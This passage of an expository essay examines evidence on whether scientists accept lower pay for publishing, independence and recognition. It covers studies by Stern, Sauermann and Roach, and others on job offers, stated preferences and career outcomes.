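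The model of time and resources can go wrong in the same way. There, an agent with no wealth spends a share α of its time earning. If an observer sees a person spend 37% of their time earning and concludes that the person's α is 0.37, the observer has only renamed the figure.

In their 1977 paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as the same for everyone and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. A Mises Daily article of the same name quotes their claim that tastes do not "differ importantly between people" and calls it startling. As a research method, their proposal has a clear advantage because researchers can measure prices and incomes and cannot simply invent them.

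But skills are nearly as easy to invent as tastes. Someone who insists that the number theorist has ordinary tastes can claim that she lacks some talent finance requires, and infer this from the fact that she isn't in finance. This is a real danger because, in the result that Mourifié and colleagues describe, skills alone can fit any distribution of earnings. Circularity is therefore a reason to demand independent evidence for either explanation, but not a reason to assume that everyone has the same goals.

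There is also some direct evidence that people's tastes differ. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) tested the Stigler-Becker framework by randomly changing people's opportunities and measuring their attitudes to risk, their competitiveness and their confidence. These differed considerably between people at any one time. None of these is a taste for money or for science, but it would be odd if people varied so much in competitiveness and hardly at all in how much they wanted to be rich.

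### Getting independent evidence of goals

One remedy is to record what people want before they choose, so that their choices can prove a prediction based on those goals wrong. The researcher also needs to measure ability at the start, because a student who expects to be bad at business may already have decided that money is unimportant.

Another method is to compare several offers made to the same person. Chloe has the same abilities whichever offer she accepts, so if she turns down 200 in finance for 80 in research, a lack of talent for finance can't be the reason. Stern (1999) used this method in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* with biologists who had just finished looking for jobs. It works only if the offers are equally serious and the researcher has recorded the other important differences between them, such as location and prospects.

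An inferred preference should also predict choices that weren't used to infer it. Chloe's decision implies that research is worth at least 120 more to her than finance, apart from pay. She should therefore turn down finance at 190, and should certainly choose research if it pays 150 and finance still pays 200. If she doesn't, either the explanation was wrong or something about her or the jobs has changed. Anyone who claims that her tastes changed needs evidence that they did.

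The last remedy is to watch what people do when pay changes. Chloe will stay in research until finance offers her more than 230, whereas Ana will leave finance if her pay there falls below 100. Economists can't observe one person facing every possible wage, but French and Taber show how to apply the same idea to groups. If half of a group of similar graduates choose research when finance would pay them 60 more, the median graduate values the other features of research at 60.

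This works only if something changes pay in one occupation without affecting how much people like the work. French and Taber's example is the price of rabbits, which affects what hunters earn but not what fishers earn. A boom in finance might not qualify, since it could make banking more glamorous as well as better paid.

Changes in the law can serve a similar purpose by altering what a job offers besides pay. Williams describes a study in which Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor examined wages in the 1910s, when American states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers. Wages fell in coal mining and lumber mills, and the data were consistent with workers there paying the full cost of the new benefits. Wages fell much less in the unionised building trades. Workers evidently exchange pay for other benefits, though their bargaining power affects how much pay they give up. But accident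 insurance is worth money to anyone, so the study supports the method more than it supports any claim about love of the work.

### When a taste is partly a means

All these methods measure how much someone values a job in total. They do not automatically separate what the person values for its own sake from what they value for the benefits they expect it to bring. Suppose a biologist accepts $20,000 a year less for three years in order to publish, and the publications then raise her salary by $15,000 a year for ten years. She gives up $60,000 and gains $150,000, so she would make the same choice even if she found writing papers tedious.

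Stern argues that career ambition alone can't explain why scientists value recognition, because their incomes rise little over their careers and some of the greatest honours, such as the Nobel Prize, come very late. This is a reasonable argument that money isn't the whole motive. But Stern also lists jobs at prestigious institutions and access to research funding among the rewards of recognition. These are also resources, so a scientist who accepts lower pay in order to publish may be trading one resource for another that is more useful in her work.

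The fund manager's choice is ambiguous in the same way. He may love money, or he may want it to endow a mathematics institute, and he would accept the higher salary in either case. To tell intrinsic goals from instrumental ones, a researcher has to find choices that don't bring such further benefits. For instance, a biologist in her last job before retirement has little career left to build, so if she still accepts lower pay for the freedom to publish, career ambition is a much less likely reason.

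## What scientists give up in pay: job offers and stated trade-offs

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists seeking permanent research jobs, most of them finishing postdoctoral fellowships, and asked for the details of every job offer they had received. He wanted to know whether they would accept lower pay because of a taste for science, meaning an intrinsic desire to choose their own problems, publish the results and earn recognition from other scientists.

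A company has two reasons to let its scientists publish. They may like publishing enough to work for less, which Stern calls the preference effect. Scientists who publish and go to conferences also hear about discoveries earlier, which makes their work more valuable to the company. Stern calls this the productivity effect, and it could raise their pay, because valuable researchers can bargain for a share of what they bring in. In his model, a job that allows publishing differs in pay from one that forbids it by:

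γ(φβ − α)

Here γ is the scientist's ability, β is what publishing adds to the company's profits per unit of ability, φ is the scientist's share of that gain, and α is what publishing is worth to the scientist per unit of ability. Suppose a scientist with an ability of 1 values publishing at 25, and her publishing adds 30 to the company's profits, of which she gets a third, or 10. The job that allows publishing then pays 15 less than the one that doesn't. In this model the pay gap understates how much she values publishing, because her share of the profits offsets part of the pay she gives up.

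Stern assumes that the best scientists gain the most from publishing, so ability multiplies both effects in his model. Science gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, and a few people make a large share of the discoveries. Companies that expect to recruit such people are therefore more likely to allow publishing. They also pay well because their staff are good, so an ordinary salary survey could easily miss the preference effect.

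### Several offers to the same biologist

Stern collected 223 job offers made to 107 biologists. He kept the research offers of the 66 people who had at least two, which left 166 offers with an average salary of about $62,000. When he pooled these offers, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3% more than jobs that didn't, a difference he could not distinguish from zero. He then added a fixed effect for each person, which controls for whatever stays the same across that person's offers, such as talent and reputation. With this control, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less.

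An invented example shows how both results can come from the same offers.

| | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that forbid publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Abler biologist | $80,000 and $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Less able biologist | $40,000 | $50,000 and $50,000 |
| Average of all offers | $66,667 | $66,667 |

Each biologist would give up 20% of her pay to publish, but average pay is the same in offers that allow publishing and offers that don't, because the more able biologist receives more of the offers that allow it.

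The real estimate is much less certain than the example. Stern's coefficient of −0.27 on the logarithm of salary corresponds to 24% less pay, but the margin of error runs from roughly 5% to 38%. About 91% of the offers allowed publishing, so only ten or so forbade it. Comparing offers made to the same person requires at least one of each kind, so the 24% estimate depends on about ten biologists at most.

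The pay discount for jobs that allowed publishing also shrinks to about 16% when Stern controls for promotion prospects, bonuses, stock options and type of employer, and to about 13% when he leaves out university and postdoctoral posts. Both results are on the edge of statistical significance.

Stern also asked whether each job would let the biologist continue their current research, which is closer to what the number theorist wants from a university. Nearly half of the offers did, so this comparison includes more people. Those offers paid about 22% less than other offers to the same person. More than half of that gap was associated with promotion, stock options and type of employer. After controlling for these, the gap was about 10%, and Stern could no longer distinguish it from zero.

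A pay discount of between 15% and 20% is a fairer summary of both versions of Stern's paper than the 25% in the working paper's abstract, which is close to the estimate before controls. The working paper's coefficient was −0.18 with its full set of controls. The version published in 2004 has no percentage in its abstract, but Williams reports that it used 164 offers and found a coefficient of −0.19 with other controls included, which she describes as a discount of about 20%.

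If companies that forbid publishing made extravagant offers to people they had little hope of hiring, scientists would seem to give up more pay to publish than they really did. According to Williams, the published version found that accepted and rejected offers had similar characteristics, and that biologists with one offer got much the same kinds of jobs as those with several. Neither check can rule out a drawback that the survey didn't ask about, such as longer hours at the companies that forbid publishing.

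Stern's baselines also roughly indicate how much ability matters. A biologist at the 75th percentile attracted offers nearly 40% above the median biologist's, and one at the 25th percentile attracted offers nearly 40% below. These people all had doctorates in biology and wanted research jobs, yet the differences were larger than the discount for publishing. The baselines could include other things, such as where each person was willing to live, but they suggest that employers' opinions of biologists explain more of the variation in their pay than a taste for science does.

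### What doctoral students say they would accept

The scientists in Stern's model differ in ability but all have the same preferences. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, examined how much those preferences vary, using a survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral students who were about to enter the job market. *The Price of Silence* (2011), an earlier version that covered 1,400 life scientists, describes the method. Respondents gave the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in whether they allowed publishing. The difference between the two salaries is how much pay a person would give up to be allowed to publish.

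Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015) reports that the median student in the larger survey wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing. Some students would not give it up at almost any price, while 24% wanted no extra pay. Among those most likely to look for industrial research jobs, over a third wanted no extra pay.

The median is close to Stern's published estimate, which implies that jobs forbidding publishing paid about 21% more. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because a pay gap depends on the marginal worker rather than the median one. Only about one in eleven of Stern's offers forbade publishing, so if a quarter of scientists don't mind secrecy, employers could have filled all those jobs from that group without paying a premium. Yet they seem to have paid a substantial one.

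Several things could explain this. Employers may not know which applicants care about publishing, or may want particular people who do. Stern's biologists may also have cared about publishing more than the average doctoral student does. But jobs in secretive companies may also have been worse in other ways, and part of Stern's discount may have been extra pay to make up for that. There were so few offers from such companies that it is hard to tell.

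Sauermann and Roach found that students who rated their own ability highly, and those at top institutions, would give up more pay for a job that let them publish. They still wanted higher pay than other students, even for those jobs. This fits Rosen's point that workers who can earn more take part of that advantage as better working conditions instead of pay.

The answers also fit the idea that goals influence pay. Students put a higher price on publishing if they cared more about recognition from peers and contributing to society, and a lower price if they cared more about money. This evidence is less circular because Sauermann and Roach did not infer the goals from the price. However, the students reported both at the same time, and they gave up no pay by naming a high price. A student who likes to think of herself as devoted to science could report scientific goals and a high price, but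 still take the better-paid job.

### Publishing as a route to better pay

Williams points out that Stern's study doesn't rule out a career motive, since publications show future employers how good a scientist is. Stern did try to account for this motive by asking the biologists to rank their offers on several scales, including how much each job would help their careers. After he adjusted for this, offers still ranked about a third of a place lower on pay for each place they rose in research quality. This makes a pure career motive less likely, although a biologist may not know how much a job will help her career.

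Sauermann and Roach (2011), in a working paper with the same main title as their later article, found that scientists publish for several reasons, including to advance science and to move to higher-paying jobs. In *The Price of Silence*, they conclude that researchers should treat publishing as a means to various ends rather than an end in itself. Some of the scientists they surveyed seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

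According to the abstract of *The Price of Silence*, people who valued publications mainly for their help in the job market wanted less extra pay to give them up than people who wanted to advance knowledge, other things being equal. This is what one would expect, because higher pay now can replace higher pay later but not a contribution to science. It also suggests that the people who would give up the most pay to publish are not mostly investing in their future earnings.

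A single round of job offers can't distinguish scientists who publish to impress other employers from those who publish to advance knowledge, but the two groups should behave differently later. Sauermann and Roach note that scientists who publish to impress other employers may demand a rise or leave once they have the publications, in which case their employer will have saved little. Those who publish to advance knowledge should be content to stay.

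### Pay over a career

*Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012) uses surveys of Americans with doctorates in science and engineering from 1995 to 2006 (33,776 observations). It groups the scientists by whether they worked in academia or industry and whether they mainly did basic research, which aims at understanding, or applied research, which aims at practical uses. The table gives their averages, some from only part of the sample. Scientists rated the importance of salary and independence from 1 to 4.

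| | Academia, basic | Academia, applied | Industry, basic | Industry, applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual pay (1995 dollars) | 55,285 | 59,236 | 74,365 | 78,632 |
| Received a grant during doctorate | 59% | 42% | 45% | 41% |
| Importance of salary | 3.39 | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| Importance of independence | 3.76 | 3.75 | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| Research spending per scientist in 2003 (2000 dollars) | 140,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

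Basic researchers in academia earned about 30% less than applied researchers in industry, although they were the most likely to have won a grant as students. Within academia, scientists who had received a grant were 13 percentage points more likely to do basic research than otherwise similar scientists, and graduates of higher-ranked doctoral programmes were also more likely to do so. Agarwal and Ohyama found no such sorting by ability in industry. A lack of scientific ability therefore doesn't explain why basic researchers in academia earned the least, though they could have lacked other skills that companies pay for.

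As expected, scientists who rated the importance of salary one point higher on a four-point scale were 12 percentage points less likely to work in academia, while those who rated independence one point higher were 10 percentage points more likely to. But the average ratings of academic and industrial scientists differed by only about a tenth of a point for salary and slightly more for independence. Nearly everyone said that both mattered, and the scale can't show how much pay someone would give up for more independence. The scientists also answered after choosing their careers, so their careers may have influenced their ratings.

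The pay gap changes with age. Basic researchers in academia start on the lowest pay of the four groups, but their pay grows the fastest and catches up with industry pay near the very end of their careers. They never recover their earlier losses, which are large in total if they could have earned industrial salaries all along. Someone who compared professors and industrial scientists in their sixties would find little difference in pay, and could wrongly conclude that the professors had given up nothing.

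Agarwal and Ohyama doubt that taste explains the whole gap. In their model, companies pair basic researchers with applied ones, which makes both more productive and raises their pay, whereas young academics often work separately. They also found that basic and applied researchers in industry earned similar amounts for most of their careers, and suggest that Stern's discount may apply only in the first few years. Their doubt is reasonable, but this evidence doesn't test it directly, because it compares different people, which Stern's method was designed to avoid, and because many applied researchers also publish.

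Balsmeier and Pellens (2016), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, estimated what academics would have earned elsewhere. This estimated wage was higher for academics who spent more time on development and lower for those who spent more time on research. Academics who do the purest research may therefore give up less pay than the average pay gap suggests, because other employers would pay less for what they do. Skill and taste are hard to separate here. A number theorist may have few skills a bank would pay for because she chose to spend twenty years on a subject she loved.

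### Low pay without a taste for science

People who give up income to take a postdoctoral post may love research, but they may also have overestimated their chances of a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent professorship. According to the University of Kansas's *Study recommends changes to postdoctoral science positions* (2017), the economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn hoped that biomedical graduates would weigh the financial and personal drawbacks of these posts against a 20% chance of getting such a job.

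Former postdocs also often earn less in industry. Diethorn and Marschke (2022) attribute this to a mismatch between the tasks of the postdoc and those of the later job. They found that a postdoc raises later pay when the tasks are similar and lowers it when they are very different. A scientist who moved to a company after a postdoc could therefore earn less for years because she had trained for different tasks, even if she now cared only about money.

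Immigration law can also make low pay look like a preference for research. Foreign students on temporary visas, who earned about 40% of new American doctorates in science and engineering, could not freely choose or change jobs. In 1992, Congress unexpectedly gave Chinese students the right to permanent residence. Lan found in *The Effects of Green Cards on the Wages and Innovations of New PhDs* that many of them then skipped postdoctoral training, and that four to eight years after graduation they earned 9% more than a comparison group. Before the law changed, an economist could have mistaken their low pay for a sign of devotion to research, when many of them evidently preferred other jobs but could not take them.

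### AI researchers and refused offers

Companies that can afford high salaries sometimes have to offer scientists something else. 9to5Mac (2015) reported that academics thought Apple's secrecy kept it from hiring the best AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said that "the really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment". In December 2016, Apple's director of AI research announced that the company would start publishing some of its work. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research in bid to attract talent* (2016) reported that the aim was to attract and keep talented staff. Apple presumably thought this would work better, or cost less, than relying on pay alone. Its decision suggests that researchers valued publishing, but doesn't show whether they valued it for its own sake or as a way to get their next job.

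When an AI researcher turns down an enormous offer, the refusal is weaker evidence than Stern's survey that goals matter more than money. The public rarely learns the full terms of either job, and refusals are more newsworthy than acceptances, so a few striking stories don't show how many people accepted. A refusal may also be a step in a negotiation that ends with the researcher accepting a larger offer.

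A researcher who turns down a large offer may expect to make more money by staying where she is. Suppose she is offered $200 million over four years but would lose her 2% stake in a start-up by leaving. If she thinks the start-up has a 60% chance of being worth $20 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, her stake has an expected value of $240 million. She could refuse the offer purely because she wants to be as rich as possible. She might also stay because the start-up gives her more computing power or more say over what it builds, in which case she is giving up money to keep another resource.

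Someone who really does give up money may already be rich. A person with $50 million who declines another $100 million shows only that more money matters little to her at that level of wealth. She might have chosen differently as a student with debts. Stern's biologists were choosing between salaries of around $60,000, where an extra $10,000 noticeably affects most people, so their choices are better evidence of how ordinary scientists trade money against other goals.

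### What scientists get in return

Many scientists say they would give up income for their goals, and Stern's comparison suggests that some do, forgoing perhaps 15% to 20% of their pay. But a 20% pay cut each year explains very little of the gap in the opening example, where the fund manager had a hundred times the number theorist's wealth. She may have made a much larger sacrifice when she first chose mathematics over finance, but Stern's study can't measure that choice because all the offers in it were for research jobs.

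Scientists also receive more in return than the pleasure of the work. Recognition brings posts and research funds, which build on each other. A scientist with an early success attracts more money and better students, and hears about promising new problems sooner, which makes another success more likely. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. An ambitious scientist may therefore accumulate students and grants as persistently as an investor accumulates shares.

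The figures on research spending are consistent with this. Basic researchers in academia were the lowest-paid group, but they worked where research spending per scientist was highest. They earned about $23,000 a year less than applied researchers in industry, while spending per scientist was about $40,000 a year higher. These are sector averages, so they don't show how much of the money any one scientist controlled.

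Many scientists also want control over what they work on. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which a university lets scientists choose their own approach, while a company can order them to follow the most profitable one. The company therefore has to pay more. The extra pay equals the chance that a scientist would prefer a different approach multiplied by how much she dislikes giving it up. If that chance is 50%, and following orders in that case is as bad for her as losing $40,000, the company must pay $20,000 more than the university. The model describes well how academics give up pay for authority over their own work, but it isn't further evidence that scientists value control, because it takes Stern's result as a starting point.

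Such control is a limited kind of power, and laboratory funds are a limited kind of resource. A professor can use a $2 million grant to hire staff and buy microscopes, but not to buy a house or retire early. Her reputation is more flexible, since it can help her win the next grant, place her students in good jobs and influence which projects other people fund. If she accepts a lower salary to get these things, she is still acquiring resources and power, but mostly in forms useful for science.

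## Studies that recorded goals and ability before careers began

A professor who says that money never mattered to her may be right, but her career may have shaped her answer. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, scientists recalled their career interests at different stages. Those who now worked outside research-focused academia remembered being most interested in an academic research career when they started their doctorates, but most interested in their current type of job by the time they finished. Their present interest in that type of job was higher still. Their interests may really have changed this way, or their later careers may have influenced their memories. Studies that ask people about their goals before they have jobs avoid this memory problem.

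Roach and Sauermann (2024), in *Academia or Industry?*, surveyed more than 3,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, first as students and again once they had full-time jobs. Students' stated career preferences, but not their ability, predicted whether they went into industrial research or became tenure-track faculty. Among those who stayed in academia, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track post rather than a less secure research or teaching job. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its analysis of job applications and offers was unfinished.

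These results suggest that the people who stayed in academia without a tenure-track post were the least able group on average, if those who entered industry were about as able as the new professors. This differs from the common account, in which the best graduates become professors and the rest go to industry. The measure of ability did predict who got tenure-track posts, which makes the first result more credible. If the measure had been too crude to predict anything, goals would have looked decisive even if ability mattered.

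However, a preference for a kind of job is very close to the outcome it predicts. If students who wanted industry jobs took them, they can't all have gone into industry because they failed to become professors, but this doesn't explain why they wanted those jobs. They might have wanted the salary, the equipment or a city where their partner could find work. *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2022) provides some of this detail. As students, the people who later went into industry cared more about pay and turning research into products, and less about freedom and basic research, than those who stayed in academia. The two groups did not differ significantly in ability.

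### Who joins startups

That paper is mainly about the choice between startups and other employers within industry. Roach and Sauermann surveyed students at 39 large American research universities in 2010 or 2013. The students rated how attractive they found different careers, "putting job availability aside", and how likely they were to start a company. Roach and Sauermann later found 2,394 of them who had taken research and development jobs in industry by 2016. About 12% of this group had joined an early-stage startup, defined as a company at most five years old with no more than 50 employees.

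| What the student preferred | Share of the sample | Share who joined a startup |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a company | 4.1% | 26.7% |
| Working for a startup | 7.6% | 23.5% |
| Working for an established firm | 36.5% | 7.5% |

The remaining 52% liked startups and established firms equally, or liked neither.

Students in the first two rows were more than three times as likely to join a startup as those in the third. But about three-quarters of the students in the first two rows joined established firms, and they made up only about a quarter of startups' hires. Nearly as many of those hires had said they preferred an established firm. The sample excludes people who founded companies. Of the graduates in industry who had hoped to become entrepreneurs, 19% did so. Goals recorded a few years earlier therefore made a large difference to people's chances of joining a startup, but where they ended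 up depended mostly on other things.

Ability also predicted who joined a startup. Roach and Sauermann measured it by the national ranking of a student's department, and found that 17.8% of graduates in the top quarter joined a startup, compared with 8.7% in the bottom quarter. Preferences and ability were unrelated. Preferences predicted who applied to startups, while ability predicted who received an offer.

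Both goals and ability were measured roughly, so the larger gap for goals doesn't show that goals mattered more. Department rank, the measure of ability, is the same for everyone in a department. It therefore misses all differences between classmates and probably makes ability look less important than it was. A five-point rating is also a rough measure of a preference, and nobody knows which measure is worse.

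*Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees?*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2024, reports that startup employees started on about 17% less pay than similar graduates at established firms. The gap was largest among the most able and lasted through their early careers. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since startup employees came from higher-ranked departments on average. The gap is about the size of the discount that Stern found for jobs that allowed publishing, though Stern compared several offers made to the same person, and this study compares different people.

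Startups often give their staff shares, so people who accept lower pay at one might still be betting on becoming rich. Roach and Sauermann argue that shares can't explain the choice, because most turn out to be worthless and few people think of them mainly as pay. They cite a survey of American workers with STEM degrees in which 10% saw startup shares primarily as financial compensation and 30% saw them as something like a lottery ticket. But people buy lottery tickets for the money, so the second figure weakens the argument. A future founder may also accept low pay for a few years as an investment in learning how to run a company.

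Two other findings count against the explanation that people joined startups as a bet. Students who preferred startups cared less about pay than those who preferred established firms, and they were no more willing to gamble in a hypothetical choice between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,000. They also cared more about freedom and about bringing research to market. People therefore probably accepted at least part of the 17% pay gap in exchange for work they liked.

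### Intentions and offers in Germany

An able scientist who stays at a university may have wanted to stay, or may never have had the chance to leave. To tell which, a researcher needs to know who received offers. For *Matching or Clashing* (2025), Dreier, Goethner and Lawson surveyed academic scientists in the German state of Thuringia from December 2019 to January 2020, asking about both intentions and offers. They then looked up where 469 of the scientists were working in June 2023.

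By then 54 of the scientists had moved to private companies. At the time of the survey, 155 reported at least one industry job offer since 2015, and 204 had an above-average intention to leave for industry. The table groups the scientists by whether their intention to leave was above average and whether they had received an offer. The numbers who moved are derived from Dreier and colleagues' published correlations. The last column gives their statistical model's estimate of each group's difference from the first, in percentage points.

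| Group | Scientists | Moved to industry | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intention, no offer | 182 | about 4 (2%) | – |
| No intention, offer | 83 | about 5 (6%) | −16.6 |
| Intention, no offer | 132 | about 27 (20%) | +2.6 |
| Intention and offer | 72 | about 18 (25%) | +5.0 |

Intentions predicted who left far better than offers did. About 22% of those who intended to leave did so, compared with 3% of the others. Of those who had received an offer, 15% left, compared with 10% of those who had not.

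Dreier and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they also report that, surprisingly, scientists with an offer and no intention to leave were the least likely to move in their model. In the simple proportions, that group moved more often (about 6%) than scientists with neither an offer nor an intention to leave (2%), although both figures rest on about five people. The model's result appears only after it corrects for unmeasured differences between the groups, such as useful contacts, that might attract offers and also make a move easier.

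The corrected estimate is hard to believe, although such a correction is reasonable in principle. An estimate of −16.6 points would mean that about 23% of these scientists, who did not intend to leave, would have moved if they had received no offer. That is more than ten times the rate among the scientists who actually had no offer and did not intend to leave. The correction also assumes that a scientist's field and knowledge of German affect moving only through intentions and offers. A statistical test did not detect a direct effect, but with only 54 moves it could easily have missed one. A safer conclusion is that an offer makes little difference to people who do not intend to leave.

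Even this result calls for caution, because the survey reached only people who were still in academia. Anyone who had accepted an offer received in 2016 had already left. The scientists who had an offer but no wish to leave had therefore mostly decided to stay already, so it is not surprising that few of them left later. The survey also did not record what the offers paid, and Dreier and colleagues counted approaches from recruitment agencies as well as companies.

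The measure of intention is also a problem. It combined three questions, which asked whether people intended to take a job in a private company, how likely they thought this was, and how often they looked for such jobs. A scientist who loved university research but expected to lose her post could truthfully have given high answers to all three. About 44% of the sample had not yet finished a doctorate, and these scientists were much more likely to intend to leave without having had an offer. Some of them were probably doctoral students who would soon have to find another job, so their answers were partly predictions based on their contracts.

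The study has other limits. Only 18% of the scientists invited to the original survey responded, and all worked in one region. Splitting the scores at the average put people with nearly identical answers into opposite groups. Dreier, Goethner and Lawson relied mainly on LinkedIn, Xing (a similar German-language site) and web searches to find out where people worked. These sources may trace people in companies more reliably than those who leave research altogether.

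Conditions can change intentions even when goals stay the same. Kritika Agarwal, in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, describes research from March 2025 in which young scientists were reconsidering academia, and whether to stay in the United States, because of disruptions to American science. Their interest in research had presumably not changed. Roach and Sauermann tried to avoid this problem by telling respondents to put job availability aside, which makes their measure a better guide to goals than the German one.

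### Elite graduate students after 25 years

The studies described so far follow people for a few years at most. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (2020), McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow traced 714 students who were in the first or second year of one of America's top 15 graduate programmes in their STEM field in 1992. The students, then aged about 25, supplied test scores and answered long questionnaires about their interests, values, personalities and plans.

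Twenty-five years later, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow classified 152 of them, or 21%, as STEM leaders. Leaders normally had to meet at least one of several criteria, such as a tenured post at a major research university, a senior job in government or at a Fortune 500 company, 20 patents, 75 publications, or $2.75 million in federal research grants. These criteria measure scientific success and the resources that come with it, but not income. Some of the non-leaders ran start-up companies or had become leaders outside science, and may well have been richer than the STEM leaders.

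The paper reports differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them. A randomly chosen leader scores higher than a randomly chosen non-leader about 58% of the time at a *d* of 0.3 and about 71% of the time at 0.77, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

| Measure | Men: leaders compared with non-leaders | Women: leaders compared with non-leaders |
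|---|---|---|
| Interest in science and investigation, age 25 | *d* = 0.30 | No significant difference |
| Valuing the discovery of truth, age 25 | *d* = 0.27 | No significant difference |
| Weekly hours of work, mid-30s | 56.5 and 49.4 (*d* = 0.77) | 51.9 and 46.0 (*d* = 0.50) |
| Graduate admission test scores | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Early interests and values only weakly predicted which men became leaders. McCabe and colleagues compared well over a hundred scales and questionnaire items for each sex, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. At a 5% significance threshold, about six in every 120 comparisons would pass by chance even if the groups were identical. They say they looked for patterns rather than relying on any single result, which is the right way to read their figures.

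The questionnaire also measured how much people valued power and personal influence, and how much they valued practical and economic usefulness. At 25, the people who later held the senior posts and large grants did not differ significantly from the others on either measure, but the men among them stood out for valuing truth. Instrumental convergence predicts something like this, because a person who mainly wants to discover things still needs staff, equipment and a secure position.

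This evidence is only suggestive. The scores for the six values had to add up to a fixed total, so they measure how much someone valued power relative to truth or beauty, not how much they wanted it overall. Leaders of both sexes also described themselves as more dominant and self-confident, and the men who became leaders had cared more about being leaders in their communities. The sample could also have been too small to detect a small difference in the desire for power.

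The largest differences are in hours worked. A man who works seven more hours a week than a colleague works about 340 more hours over a 48-week year. In the model of time and resources, differences in how people use their time are a sign of different goals. But the hours in the table come from a survey taken about ten years after the first, when many of the future leaders would already have been in demanding jobs. Long hours might have helped them get those jobs, or the jobs might have required long hours.

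The earlier answers give some support to the first view. As students, men who became leaders spent about 15 hours a week on leisure, while the other men spent about 19 and were keener to work short hours and avoid working weekends. Women who became leaders spent 58 hours a week on research and study as students, compared with 51 for the other women.

People's working hours are evidence of their goals only if they can choose those hours. In their mid-30s, 64% of the male leaders and 48% of the female leaders were parents. McCabe and colleagues note that parenthood makes heavier demands on women, and that they did not study why people's priorities changed. A woman who worked 46 hours a week may have wanted more time with her children, or may have had nobody else to look after them.

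### Students who wanted to be rich

If goals explain differences in wealth, students who want to be rich should end up richer. *Zeroing in on the dark side of the American Dream* (Nickerson et al., 2003) used data collected in the right order to test this, with goals recorded first. According to *Study Nickerson et al. (2003)* in the World Database of Happiness, 12,894 American students rated the personal importance of being very well off financially in 1976, on a scale from "not important" to "essential". Researchers followed up between 1995 and 1997, and 45% of the students did not respond.

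The main finding was that students who had cared more about being well off were slightly less satisfied with their lives two decades later, and that this difference shrank as household income rose. Income mattered more to the satisfaction of people who had wanted it. This is evidence that the students' answers reflected their actual goals, because if they had ticked "essential" without much thought, their answers should not have predicted how much income would matter to them in middle age.

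The published figures are only weak evidence about whether wanting money led people to get it. The coefficient linking the 1976 goal to later satisfaction was −0.04 to two decimal places, both before and after adjusting for later household income. If students who wanted money had become much richer, and income made people more satisfied, their extra income should have offset part of the goal's negative effect, and adjusting for it should have made the coefficient more negative. Since the coefficient didn't change, either the goal raised income only modestly or income did little for satisfaction on average, but we can't tell which from these two numbers. Household income also includes a spouse's earnings, so it is an imperfect measure of what the former students acquired through their own work.

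### Goals that change during training

A career is less likely to have shaped goals that were recorded early, but those goals may change before the person starts work. In *The declining interest in an academic career*, Roach and Sauermann (2017) surveyed 854 doctoral students in their first or second year and again three years later. At the start, 80% found an academic research career attractive. By the second survey, 25% of all the students had lost interest in one and 5% had gained it, so the first survey's answers were out of date for 30% of them.

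Learning how scarce faculty jobs were does not seem to explain why some students lost interest in academia. Students who kept their interest lowered their estimate of a graduate's chance of a faculty job from 49% to 34%, and those who lost it lowered theirs from 49% to 29%. The two declines were not significantly different, and changes in these estimates did not predict who lost interest once Roach and Sauermann took other factors into account.

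Changes in what students wanted from their work were much more closely connected with losing interest.

| Share who rated it interesting or important | Kept interest: first and second survey | Lost interest: first and second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 92% and 92% | 87% and 53% |
| Freedom to choose projects | 92% and 88% | 86% and 61% |
| Turning research into products | 42% and 38% | 44% and 55% |
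| Salary | 79% and 80% | 78% and 80% |

Students who turned away from academia had not become more interested in money. Four-fifths of both groups called salary important, both before and after. If those students went on to earn more in industry than their classmates did in universities, the difference would follow from a change in how they felt about research, though someone who saw only their pay might assume they had come to care more about money.

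Roach and Sauermann caution that students' career preferences may have changed before their tastes did. A student who decides to leave academia for some other reason may then persuade herself that she never cared much for basic research. The data can't rule this out, because each survey measured career preferences and tastes at the same time.

Students who stayed interested in academia also raised their rating of their own research skill, from 6.4 to 7.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the others' rating stayed at 6.0. The number of papers students had published rose by similar amounts in both groups.

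Ability can shape goals, which makes it harder to separate their effects. Suppose a student does worse than her peers, concludes that research is not for her, and takes a job at a company. A study that records her preference just before she graduates will attribute her choice to her goals, even though she wanted the job partly because of her ability, or what she believed her ability to be. Roach and Sauermann find that preferences explain who goes into industry and ability does not, but some of the effect they attribute to preferences may come from ability.

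### Why ability can look unimportant among elite students

In the study of elite graduate students, test scores did not predict who became a leader. McCabe and colleagues do not conclude that ability was irrelevant, because they call the test inappropriate for measuring differences in mathematical reasoning among these students. The students averaged 742 out of 800 on the mathematical part, and about 30% of the men had the maximum score. A perfect score was only at about the 92nd percentile of all test-takers, so the test couldn't distinguish a very good mathematician from an extraordinary one. It also didn't measure spatial ability, which earlier research had linked to success in STEM.

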